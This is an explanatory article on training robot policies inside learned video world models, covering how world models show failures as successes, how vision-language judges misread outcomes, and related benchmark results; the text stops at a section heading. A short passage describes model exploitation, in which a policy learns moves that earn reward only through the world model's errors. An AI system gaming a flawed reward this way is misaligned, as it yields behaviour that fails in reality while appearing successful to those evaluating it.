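# World-model hallucination and vision-language judge errors in training on synthetic experience

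## Training robots on imagined experience

A robot policy is a trained system that chooses a robot's next movements from camera images and an instruction such as "put the eggplant into the blue sink". Many of the newer policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large networks that first learn to relate images and text and then learn to output arm and gripper movements. Most of this second stage is imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy until it reproduces what they did. The quality and variety of these demonstrations limit what the policy can do. To get past that limit, the policy has to practise by attempting the task, finding out whether the attempt worked, and changing in response.

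In 2025 and 2026, several research groups moved this practice from real robots to generated video. In their systems, a learned world model generates a video of each attempt by predicting the next camera images from the past ones and an action. A success judge decides from the video whether the robot completed the task. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Both components make mistakes. A world model may show the eggplant landing in the sink when the real gripper would have dropped it on the way, and a judge may accept a video in which the eggplant ends up beside the sink. In both cases, the policy learns from a failure labeled as a success.

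### What a real attempt costs

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured what a robot's practice requires, using a very cheap six-motor arm that they printed and assembled themselves. For each attempt to move a cube into or out of a tray, their software logged the time taken, the distance the joints travelled (a stand-in for motor wear) and any help from a person. Attempts took 18 to 48 seconds. Failed attempts tended to take the longest because they ran to the 48-second time limit, and in the first ten-minute session they took up 56% of the time that a policy was controlling the arm.

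That arm mostly reset its own scene, because its two tasks undo each other. Usually a person does this. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes the normal routine, in which someone stays for the whole session to watch the robot, put the objects back between attempts and write down the score. One thorough evaluation of OpenVLA, a well-known VLA model, and its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of this labour, with no training involved. AutoEval's automated station, which uses a learned policy to reset the scene and a learned classifier to score attempts, manages about 500 attempts in 24 hours.

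Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, can easily need more than that. Its most stable variants need fresh attempts after every change to the policy, so *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them impractical on real robots.

The older substitute is a physics simulator. An engineer has to build every scene, and contact and friction are hard to reproduce. Cloth and liquids are harder still. The real world also looks different from the rendered images on which the policy has practised. A world model avoids the need to build scenes by learning from recordings of robots in action. It can then start an attempt in a new scene from a single photograph, if the scene is similar enough to the recordings. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a world model used this way as a learned environment, in which a VLA policy acts, collects rewards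 and improves.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the task is to put an eggplant into a blue sink. The settings below come from World-Gymnast, a system of this kind that Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) built around an openly available policy and world model.

1. The loop starts from one photograph of the scene, 256 by 256 pixels, and the written instruction.
2. The policy takes both and outputs a chunk of five actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: six for the position and orientation of the gripper, one for whether it is open or closed.
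3. The world model takes the photograph and the actions and generates the images that should follow. It works like other video generators, turning random noise into a picture over several steps, except that the robot's actions steer the result.
4. The newest generated image goes back to the policy, which outputs five more actions. Policy and world model alternate in this way for up to forty actions.
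5. The judge, here OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, receives every third image, the instruction, and a note that a generated video may contain artefacts. It writes two or three sentences of reasoning and ends with a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
6. The score becomes the reward, and a training step changes the policy.

The sequence from step 1 to step 4 is an imagined rollout. A real rollout is the same kind of sequence, recorded while the policy acts in the real environment or in a simulator that an experiment uses in its place.

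The photograph is the only real image in this loop. From the second chunk onward, the policy reacts to generated images, so an early error in the video influences the actions that follow. The world model in World-Gymnast also keeps only the 20 most recent frames as context. Around the middle of a forty-step rollout, the photograph drops out of that window, and every later image is based on earlier generated ones. The reward is a single digit for the whole sequence, with no indication of which movement earned it.

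Other systems use different kinds of judges. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which also retrains its world model as it goes, fine-tunes a smaller vision-language model on labelled robot videos and accepts a rollout when the probability of the answer "yes" exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the judge stricter. Some world models predict the reward along with the images, so one network is both world model and judge.

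### Two ways to update the policy

Filtered fine-tuning is the simpler method. The policy produces a batch of rollouts, the judge accepts or rejects each one, and the policy then trains by ordinary imitation on the accepted ones, as though a person had demonstrated them. Guo and colleagues write this as a weighted loss in which each image-action pair gets weight 1 if its rollout was accepted and 0 if it was rejected. The policy therefore learns nothing from rejected rollouts, including what to avoid. It trains on every movement in an accepted rollout, including any clumsy or irrelevant ones.

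Many strong VLA models generate actions by flow matching, which turns noise into an action step by step and gives no explicit probability for the result. Imitation is a practical choice for these models because, unlike standard reinforcement learning, it doesn't require that probability.

The second method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics problems. It compares each rollout with others from the same starting point. The policy attempts the eggplant task several times from the same photograph, with some randomness in its choice of actions so that the attempts differ, and the judge scores each one. Rollout k, with reward r_k, then receives an advantage:

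A_k = (r_k − mean) / (standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes a rollout's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the outcome.

If the judge accepts three rollouts in a group of eight, the group size in World-Gymnast, the rewards are three ones and five zeros. Their mean is 0.375, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do.

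Suppose instead that the judge accepts only one of the eight. Its advantage is then about +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others. With seven accepted the picture reverses, and the single rejected rollout gets −2.65. In general, if the judge accepts k rollouts out of G, an accepted one gets √((G − k)/k) and a rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)). If the verdicts are unanimous, every reward equals the mean, and the group teaches nothing. World-Gymnast discards such groups. (It also divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller and changes nothing else.)

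Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, a group's combined update points from the average rejected rollout toward the average accepted one, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. That standard deviation is 0.5 when the judge splits a group of eight evenly and about 0.33 when it accepts one or seven. The result holds for the first step after sampling. Over further steps, GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy. Once an action's probability has moved a certain distance in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. In World-Gymnast, the limits are 1.28 times the old probability for increases and 0.8 times for decreases.

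The most important difference between the two methods is that filtered fine-tuning ignores rejected rollouts, while GRPO uses them as examples of what to avoid. In both, the judge's verdict is the only information about success.

### Reality, the video and the verdict

For each imagined rollout of the eggplant task, training uses only the judge's decision on whether to accept the generated video. That decision is separate from whether the video shows the eggplant in the sink, and from whether the same actions, sent to the real arm from the same starting scene, would put it there.

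Running the policy on the real task doesn't show what these exact actions would have done in reality, because a real robot would have received different images along the way and might have moved differently. Researchers can instead compare real and imagined outcomes for the same actions by replaying the recorded actions of a real attempt inside the world model, as *Rollback* (2026) does with attempts that are known to have failed.

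A hallucination is a plausible-looking prediction that differs from what the same actions would cause in reality. The judge makes a false positive error when it accepts a failure and a false negative error when it rejects a success. In the table, these two terms refer to what the video shows, because the judge receives only the video.

| In reality | In the video | Judge | Source of error | Effect on training |
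|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Accepts | None | Good example kept |
| Success | Success | Rejects | Judge (false negative) | Good example lost |
| Success | Failure | Accepts | World model and judge | Good actions kept, with misleading images |
| Success | Failure | Rejects | World model | Good example lost |
| Failure | Success | Accepts | World model | False success |
| Failure | Success | Rejects | World model and judge | Failure kept out by luck |
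| Failure | Failure | Accepts | Judge (false positive) | False success |
| Failure | Failure | Rejects | None | Failure kept out |

A false success is an imagined rollout that the judge accepts although its actions would fail in reality, whether the world model or the judge made the mistake. The two rows that produce false successes need different fixes. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, includes a case where the world model is at fault. The real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video shows it lifting the carton cleanly, and nothing in the images looks wrong. A more accurate judge would accept that video with more confidence. If the video instead showed the carton still on the table and the judge accepted it anyway, the judge would need improvement, and a better world model would not help.

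The losses of good examples divide in the same way, and how much they hurt depends on the update. Under filtered fine-tuning, the policy has one fewer example to learn from. Under GRPO, if the judge wrongly rejects a good rollout but accepts another in its group, the good rollout gets a negative advantage, and training pushes the policy away from movements that would have worked.

In two rows the errors cancel, and the verdict matches reality by accident. The accepted rollout is still harmful, because filtered fine-tuning would teach the policy to link sound movements with images of an eggplant falling when a real one would not.

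The table compares only final outcomes, so a video in which the eggplant passes through the rim of the sink and comes to rest inside counts as correct if the real eggplant would also have ended up there. The physics is still wrong, and a policy that trains on enough such videos may learn to move the eggplant straight at the rim. Behaviour that earns predicted reward only because of the world model's errors is called model exploitation.

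### Two meanings of "on-policy update"

In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it. When training includes a world model, such data can update two things.

In on-policy training, the next imagined rollouts after each update come from the updated policy, so it practises on its current habits and mistakes. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, contrast this with using a world model as a "data engine", which produces a set of training examples for a learner. In on-policy training, the policy's actions shape the generated videos, and errors compound along the paths it chooses. The whole process can run on a computer while the world model stays frozen.

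GRPO normally keeps sampling rollouts from the current policy as it trains, but filtered fine-tuning can too. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes a version of filtered fine-tuning that samples once from the initial model from an "online" version that keeps sampling from the current one. Comparing GRPO with one-off filtered fine-tuning therefore changes both how old the rollouts are and whether training penalizes failures.

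The world model also needs updating, which requires running the real robot. A world model learns from recordings of earlier policies or human operators. As training changes the policy, it tries movements and reaches positions that are rare in those recordings, and the model's predictions become less reliable there. In the framework Zhou, Jiang and colleagues describe, the improved policy runs on the real task for a limited number of attempts after a phase of imagined training. The world model then trains further on these attempts together with the old recordings, and imagined training resumes in the updated model. The world model is updated rarely compared with the policy, because each round brings back the drawbacks of real attempts.

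A system can train its policy on-policy without refreshing its world model, or the reverse. The basic World-Gymnast procedure trains the policy on-policy with GRPO inside a fixed world model, and Sharma and colleagues treat refreshing that model as a separate procedure. VLAW refreshes its world model with real rollouts from the current policy in every round, but updates the policy by filtered fine-tuning. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) lists the stages of its training algorithm: collect rollouts in the environment and adapt the world model to them, generate imagined rollouts, filter these, and fine-tune the policy. The policy and the world model therefore get their fresh data from different places. The policy gets more imagined video, which can contain the same hallucinations as before, while the world model gets a record of what the robot's actions really did.

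## How learned world models hallucinate

In most video world models, an encoder first compresses each camera image into a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent code. A dynamics model takes the recent codes and the robot's next action and predicts the next code, and a decoder turns that code back into an image. For a longer rollout, the model repeats the prediction, using its own earlier predictions as input. An error can enter at any of these steps and carry into the later ones.

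In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) examined these stages one at a time. They trained a world model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. They identified three kinds of hallucination and linked each to a different part of the process.

### Errors at each stage

The encoder in this model reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, to 4,096 numbers. It can compress that far only because it has learned what the scenes in its training data look like. When a scene is unlike any of them, the encoder and decoder tend to replace it with the nearest familiar one. Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination. For example, when the model is shown a maze that was not in the training data, it may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw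 the walls of a different maze. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the wrong maze. A better dynamics model would not help, because the error occurs before any prediction.

The decoder can cause similar errors. If the dynamics model predicts a code that corresponds to no real scene, the decoder still produces an image from it, which may have a changed layout or an object that was never there.

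The dynamics model typically fails by making predictions that hardly depend on the action, which Hansen and Wang call action marginalization. In the eggplant task, such a model would show the eggplant landing in the sink whether the gripper held it all the way there or let go halfway. To detect the problem, they shuffle the actions within a batch, so that each scene is paired with an action from another recording, and measure how much the prediction error grows. If the error with shuffled actions is no more than 1.1 times the error with the correct ones, they count the actions as ignored. This is a serious fault in a training environment because differences in reward within a GRPO group then come mostly from random noise in the video generator, and the policy learns to favor actions that were rewarded by chance.

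The third kind, scene divergence, appears when the model predicts many steps in a row. Small errors always accumulate in a long rollout, but Hansen and Wang reserve the term for physically implausible events. In their example from the video game Pong, the model predicts that the ball jumps back into play just as a player scores. They see such events most often in situations that are rare in the training data.

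### Three warning signals

In an imagined rollout there is no real image to compare with, so any warning has to come from the model's own computations. Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels or extra training.

The round-trip residual tests whether a predicted code survives being turned into an image and back. If ẑ is the code that the dynamics model predicts for the next frame, then

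u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

For a familiar scene, the second code is close to the first. An invented object or a corrupted layout tends to change between the first code and the second, which makes the residual large.

Flow instability, u_f, is measured inside the dynamics model, which turns random noise into the next code over several small steps. At each step the model has an estimate of the finished code, and u_f is the average distance this estimate moves between steps in the second half of the process. The estimate settles early when the scene and action clearly determine what comes next, but keeps moving when they do little to determine it.

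The variance between seeds, u_s, measures how much the model's predicted codes for the next frame differ when it repeats the prediction from the same past and action but with different random noise. A higher variance means the model has learned less about that situation from the data.

All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by m, the typical size of the change in the code from one step to the next:

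u_norm = u / m

They tested the normalized signals on about 9,000 recorded sequences that the model had not seen, each 24 frames long, from all 200 tasks. For each sequence, they measured how much closer the predicted images were to the real ones than a video that repeats the last frame. The rank correlation between this gain and each signal was about −0.80, so stronger warnings went with worse rollouts.

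A second test measured how well the signals identify tasks in which the model ignores actions or does worse than the repeated frame (divergence). The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen affected task scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The signals reached 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for divergence. The amount of motion in the scene, used alone, reached 0.80 and 0.93. The signals are therefore clearly useful for finding ignored actions, but for divergence they offer almost no improvement over motion, a much simpler measure.

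These results come from simulated tasks and a model with 350 million parameters. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results carry over to real robot data or to models with billions of parameters. The world model that Zhou and colleagues use for robot training has about 5 billion. Robot training also depends on judging whether a task succeeded, but the signals correlate with image similarity, which is a poor guide to success. A model that always draws a clean, familiar-looking success could produce stable codes that agree across seeds, which might keep all three signals low.

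### Generated frames as input

Two causes of hallucination matter most for training policies. One is that the world model makes predictions from its own earlier output. It normally learns to continue from real images, but in a rollout only the starting image is real. If a generated image puts the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next prediction starts from the misplaced gripper.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the world model imagines a successful grasp but the real robot fails to grasp the object. They define hallucination as this kind of mismatch in outcomes, arising while the policy interacts with the world model. Their definition is narrower than Hansen and Wang's. Under it, a blurred background would not count as hallucination if the imagined outcome of the grasp matched the real one.

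The world model has two features meant to limit hallucination. It always keeps the first real image of the rollout in its context as a fixed reference for the scene's layout and appearance. During training, it also receives slightly noisy versions of the other context frames, so it learns to continue from imperfect images like the ones it will later generate.

### Failures drawn as successes

The other cause is the training data. Robot data sets consist mainly of demonstrations that worked, because their purpose is imitation. In such data, a gripper that closes around an eggplant nearly always lifts it. *MiraBench* uses the term "optimism bias" for the result, which is that the model predicts success for actions that should fail. It describes the model's prediction as a product of two parts:

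p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

A world model's prediction combines what usually happens in such a scene with the influence of the action. If nearly every recording ends in success, the usual outcome can outweigh the action's influence even when the action is plainly wrong.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can fit such data without using the actions. Suppose that the recordings contain only one action for each scene x, so that the action is always a = π(x). For any predictor of success f(x, a), we can define another, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), that depends only on the scene. The two agree on every recorded example, so they have the same training error, and nothing in the data favours f over h. The proof doesn't show that a trained network will behave like h, since networks can learn about an action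 from similar scenes in which someone did something different.

Some released models come close to h. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran the altered actions in the simulator to find which failed. Then they tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images together with a value for expected success. The average predicted value was 0.601 on 484 verified failures from one group of tasks and 0.603 on their successful counterparts.

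Guo and colleagues tested the generated video itself, using 50 recorded clips in which a real robot arm touches or moves an object (30 successes and 20 failures). For each clip, they gave the world model the same real starting image and the recorded actions, then checked whether the generated video showed the same outcome. They compared a version of the model given extra training on expert demonstrations only with one also trained on real rollouts of the policy, including its failures. The image scores in the last two columns come from a separate set of 256 clips. Higher PSNR and lower FVD are better.

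| Extra training data | Real successes shown as success | Real successes shown as failure | Real failures shown as failure | Real failures shown as success | PSNR | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 19.87 | 99.98 |
| Expert demonstrations and policy rollouts | 26 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 21.77 | 64.12 |

With expert data alone, the model turned 11 of the 20 failures into successes. These made up 28% of the 39 clips in which it showed a success, and even a perfect judge would have accepted them. With the policy rollouts added, the model turned only 1 of the 20 failures into a success, out of 27 clips in which it showed one. Missed successes rose from 2 to 4 out of 30, a difference small enough to be chance.

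The experiment supports the missing-failures explanation but doesn't isolate it. The second model had more data overall, and the additional data showed the policy's own movements, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of which failures help. They trained two copies of Cosmos Policy for the same length of time on the same successful replays. One copy also received 140 new failures of a policy, while the other received 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. After training, the average difference in predicted value between successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the copy given the policy's failures and 0.124 for the copy given the altered demonstrations.

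This is likely because an altered demonstration shows two outcomes from the same situation, and only the actions can explain the difference. However, the test favoured this method because the test failures were also altered demonstrations. Xu and colleagues do not conclude that policy failures are useless, and Guo and colleagues' result suggests they can be very useful.

Measuring optimism alone can be misleading, since a model that predicts failure for everything is never too optimistic. On LIBERO's longest tasks, Cosmos Policy gave a value above 0.5 to only 2.5% of the failing sequences, but also to almost none of the successful ones. Guo and colleagues' model avoids this problem, since it still showed 26 of the 30 successes.

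The same caution applies to a result in *MiraBench*. After further training on successful recordings, a model called DreamDojo rendered 23.1% of failures as failures, down from 48.7%. But before that training, DreamDojo completed only 14% of tasks even when given the right actions, compared with 92% afterwards. Some of its earlier "correct" failures may therefore have come from a general inability to show a finished task.

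### Why good images can show the wrong outcome

In the table above, an increase of about 2 in PSNR accompanies a drop from 11 false successes to 1. Nobody could have guessed the second change from the first. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a generated image with the real one pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. The result is in decibels.

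PSNR can score a generated image with the wrong outcome above one with the right outcome. Suppose an image has 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the eggplant covers 20 by 20 of them. The eggplant is beside the sink in the real image but in the sink in the generated one. The generated image is then wrong at 400 pixels where the eggplant is missing and 400 where it should not be, which is 1.2% of the image. If each of these pixels is off by 0.5, the mean squared error is about 0.003 and the PSNR is about 25. A second generated image, with the eggplant in the right place but every pixel too bright by 0.06, has a larger error of 0.0036 and a lower PSNR of about 24. The gap grows over a whole clip, because the eggplant is in the wrong place only at the end, while the brightness error is in every frame.

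The Fréchet video distance (FVD) has a different weakness because it never compares a generated video with the real video of the same actions. A separate network turns each video into a list of features, and FVD compares the mean and covariance of these features across a set of real videos and a set of generated ones. If a model showed five failures as successes and five successes as failures, the mean and covariance could barely change.

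According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), image metrics are easy to compute and good at catching severe visual errors, while measures of whether a model predicts the consequences of an action are less standardized. Some researchers now check visual quality separately. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) has a vision-language model look for deformed robot parts, vanishing objects and impossible motion, and instructs it not to count missed grasps, dropped objects or failed tasks as defects in themselves. A video can therefore pass the check and still show the wrong outcome for the robot's actions.

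The gap is widest for near-successes, in which the robot misses by a little. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing models such as Cosmos-Predict 2, a video world model from NVIDIA, often show a successful grasp when the gripper's real path would have missed the object. Until contact, the near-miss and the successful grasp look almost identical and their actions differ very little, yet their outcomes are opposite. A model trained only on successes will treat the small difference in actions as unimportant, and a training objective that averages over the whole image penalizes the mistake only slightly.

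Near-successes are also common in practice, because policies already trained on demonstrations tend to fail this way. Liu and colleagues trained their world model on such cases. It averaged a PSNR of 26.6 on LIBERO, but the share of its videos with the correct outcome still ranged from 78% to 94% across tasks.

### Data coverage, model design and scale

Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate mainly because of poor data coverage, meaning too few training examples of a situation and the actions possible in it. If they are right, larger networks would do little to reduce hallucination unless the data changed too.

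Part of Hansen and Wang's evidence concerns the encoder and decoder, which reproduced images with a PSNR of 38.3 on ten tasks from the training data but only 17.3 on ten new tasks. A publicly available encoder and decoder, trained on far more video, scored about 36.5 on both sets. After further training on recordings from the new tasks, their own version reached 38.0 on those tasks. Since the networks were similar in size, the training data are the obvious explanation for the low score on new tasks.

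The 20 tasks with the most recordings made up 26% of all frames and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7%, so they also sampled every task equally in a further round of training. The ratio that measures sensitivity to actions rose by 0.02 when they did this only for the encoder and decoder, and by 0.29 when they did it for the dynamics model as well, with the same number of training steps.

The number of frames recorded for a task barely predicted whether the model would hallucinate in it, with an AUROC of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergence. If coverage is the cause, it must mean variety in scenes and actions. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues increased their world model's training data from 1,500 to 2,500 rollouts of the same policy, the average success of policies trained inside the model rose only from 75.8% to 77.5%.

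Hansen and Wang trained a model of only one size, so their experiments do not test scale. *MiraBench* compares models at 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger DreamDojo kept objects more consistent, but it preserved only 12.8% of failures, compared with 48.7% for the smaller one. With further training on successful recordings, the share fell from 23.1% in the smaller version to 12.8% in the larger. In another model, Cosmos-GR1, it fell from 17.5% to 15.4%. Automated judges produced these scores, so the small differences mean little, but the larger model did not preserve more failures in any of the three pairs. This fits the explanation based on training data, since a larger network trained on successes can learn more precisely what success looks like.

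A world model's design affects how well it holds together over a long rollout, so the case that design doesn't matter is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues removed features from their world model one at a time while keeping the same 1,500 training rollouts. FVD over 512 frames (lower is better) rose from 73.5 to 123.5 without the permanent first image, and to 77.3 without the noise on the context frames. These scores measure only the images, which limits what they can show.

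Liu and colleagues tested how data and model design each affect the outcomes of generated videos. Their model has an extra output that predicts at each step whether the task has succeeded, and they train it on this prediction together with the video. The table gives the share of generated videos whose outcome matched the real one.

| Version of the world model | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Real robot |
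|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without near-success data | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Without success prediction | 68% | 70% | 80% |

Removing the near-successes did more harm in every column, which supports Hansen and Wang's emphasis on data. But removing the success prediction lowered results by 10 to 24 percentage points with the same recordings, so a model can be trained on the relevant examples and still not make full use of them.

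The two explanations also overlap. Adding noise to context frames is a design choice that needs no new recordings, but it works by exposing the model to inputs that the original data lacked. Adding success prediction changes the network, but it also supplies labels that help the model learn which small differences in the video matter. "Primarily a data problem" fairly describes the model's tendency to predict success for actions that should fail, since the missing examples are easy to identify and adding them has had the largest measured effect. It is a less convincing description of errors that build up over a long rollout, because even a model trained on excellent coverage of real scenes has to continue from its own imperfect images.

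## How vision-language judges misread success

The judge can misread the video even when the world model predicts the right outcome. The verdict depends on the frames the judge receives, the question it answers and the rule that turns its output into acceptance or rejection.

### From frames to a verdict

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give most of their judges only the final frame of an attempt, which shows where an object ended up but not how it got there or whether it is still moving. Other judges receive eight, sixteen or more frames spread over the video, but they can still miss a drop that happens between two frames.

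Guan and colleagues' question states the instruction and ends: "Did the robot successfully complete the instruction? Answer with Yes or No." With an openly available model, they can read off the probability of each answer and compute

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, then p is 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts the attempt, while a stricter one of 0.8, like the one Guo and colleagues use, rejects it. Many commercial models return only the answer, so users can't adjust the cut-off.

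Other judges output a progress score, such as a number from 1 to 5, and the user has to choose the cut-off for success. The choice matters most for near misses. If a finished task deserves a 5 and a near miss a 4, a one-point error can make a failure count as a success.

General-purpose models such as GPT-4o can judge whether a robot followed any instruction without being trained on robot data. Reward models such as RoboReward and Robometer are general models trained further on scored robot videos from many tasks. For a single task, a small classifier may be enough. One of Guan and colleagues' judges is a logistic regression on image features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. It takes little compute to run, but it doesn't take an instruction as input, so each new task needs its own labelled examples. Guo and colleagues compromise by fine-tuning their judge on real rollouts of the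 same tasks it will judge.

### Training a judge on failures

Reward models, like world models, have too few failures to train on. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from recordings of successes. They changed only the instruction for a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. With these examples and some natural failures, they trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to score attempts from 1 to 5.

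Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes whose scores a person has checked. It measures mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score. About a third of the episodes come from RoboArena, a collection of real policy evaluations with natural failures and human scores. The table shows six of the 22 models they tested.

| Judge | Error on all episodes | Error on RoboArena |
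|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (starting point of RoboReward 8B) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's error by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. Most of the gain therefore came from test episodes whose failures Lee and colleagues had created by the same method as the training failures. An experiment with the smaller model supports this. Removing the artificial failures from its training data raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its error on RoboArena (0.806 with them, 0.797 without).

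The mean absolute error also doesn't show the direction of mistakes or where on the scale they occur. Scoring a near miss as 5 instead of 4 is a one-point error, and so is scoring a complete failure as 2 instead of 1, but only the first is likely to create a false positive.

Lee and colleagues then used the judges to give rewards for reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, with 20 test attempts per result. On a task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the policy began at 5% success. It reached 75% when a person gave the rewards, 50% with RoboReward 8B and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. On a drawer task, it began at 10% and reached 90%, 80% and 45% with the same three reward sources, in that order. The automatic judge that did better on the benchmark also produced the better policy on both tasks, although two tasks and two automatic judges are a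 small sample.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts that have no progress scores to help train a model of the same name. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment, but easy to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. The model therefore learns to pick the better of two videos, as well as to predict progress and success at each frame. Its training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

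The evaluation used 976 new recordings from three institutions and two main measures. The first, value-order correlation, measures whether predicted progress rises with time in successful videos. Robometer scored 0.94 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.88. But a model that tracked only elapsed time would score a perfect 1, so this measure reveals little about how well a model recognizes failure.

The second measure, Kendall's tau, compares attempts at the same task that failed, partly succeeded or succeeded:

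τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer had a tau of 0.64 and RoboReward 8B had 0.47. If there were no ties, Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress had a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos to the training raised it to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The value-order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so it would not have shown the improvement.

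Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 100 attempts, of which 70 had failed. Robometer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. These scores are hard to interpret because failures were common. If F1 treats failures as the class to detect, a judge that labeled every attempt a failure would score about 0.82 on the pooled attempts.

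Averages can also hide a judge's weakness on one type of failure. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gives top scores when the robot picks up the wrong object. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer separates successes from failures well overall (AUROC 0.85) but barely separates successes from wrong-object failures (0.54).

### Unfamiliar robots and small details

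*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.62. On RoboRewardBench, RoboReward 8B had ranked first and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash twelfth. The two benchmarks require different outputs, which may explain part of the reversal. However, five of the specialized models in FailBench can be compared directly with the general model they started from, and all five did worse. Training on one collection of failures can evidently make a judge less reliable on others. The 13 judges did not include Robometer or the largest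 models of 2026, so 0.77 is not an upper limit for current judges.

Judges did best when an object's movement settled the outcome, but they were close to guessing when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg sat fully in its hole. On a set of precise assembly tasks, the best score was 0.60 and the average was 0.52.

In such videos, the detail that decides the outcome may cover only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had a model choose the region that would settle the outcome, without telling it what the outcome was, and cropped the video to that region. Cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. The small size of these details therefore seems to explain only some of the errors.

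Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, an open model that scored 0.75. When the images were ambiguous, the model tended to conclude that the robot had succeeded. More reasoning did not help, and its wrong verdicts came with longer reasoning than its right ones. The researchers examined this tendency closely only in this model.

Lee and colleagues give examples of such errors. In one video, a gripper misses the handle of a drawer and the drawer stays closed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. Asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and that the arm pulled the box back. In another, the robot holds a toy monkey above a towel, but the model described the robot placing it on the towel. Both descriptions name the objects correctly but add the way the task would usually end.

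The model also made the opposite mistake, giving 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer. Its description of the video stopped with the gripper about to grasp the handle, so it missed the end of the video. A tendency to assume success can't explain that error.

### The same outcome from four cameras

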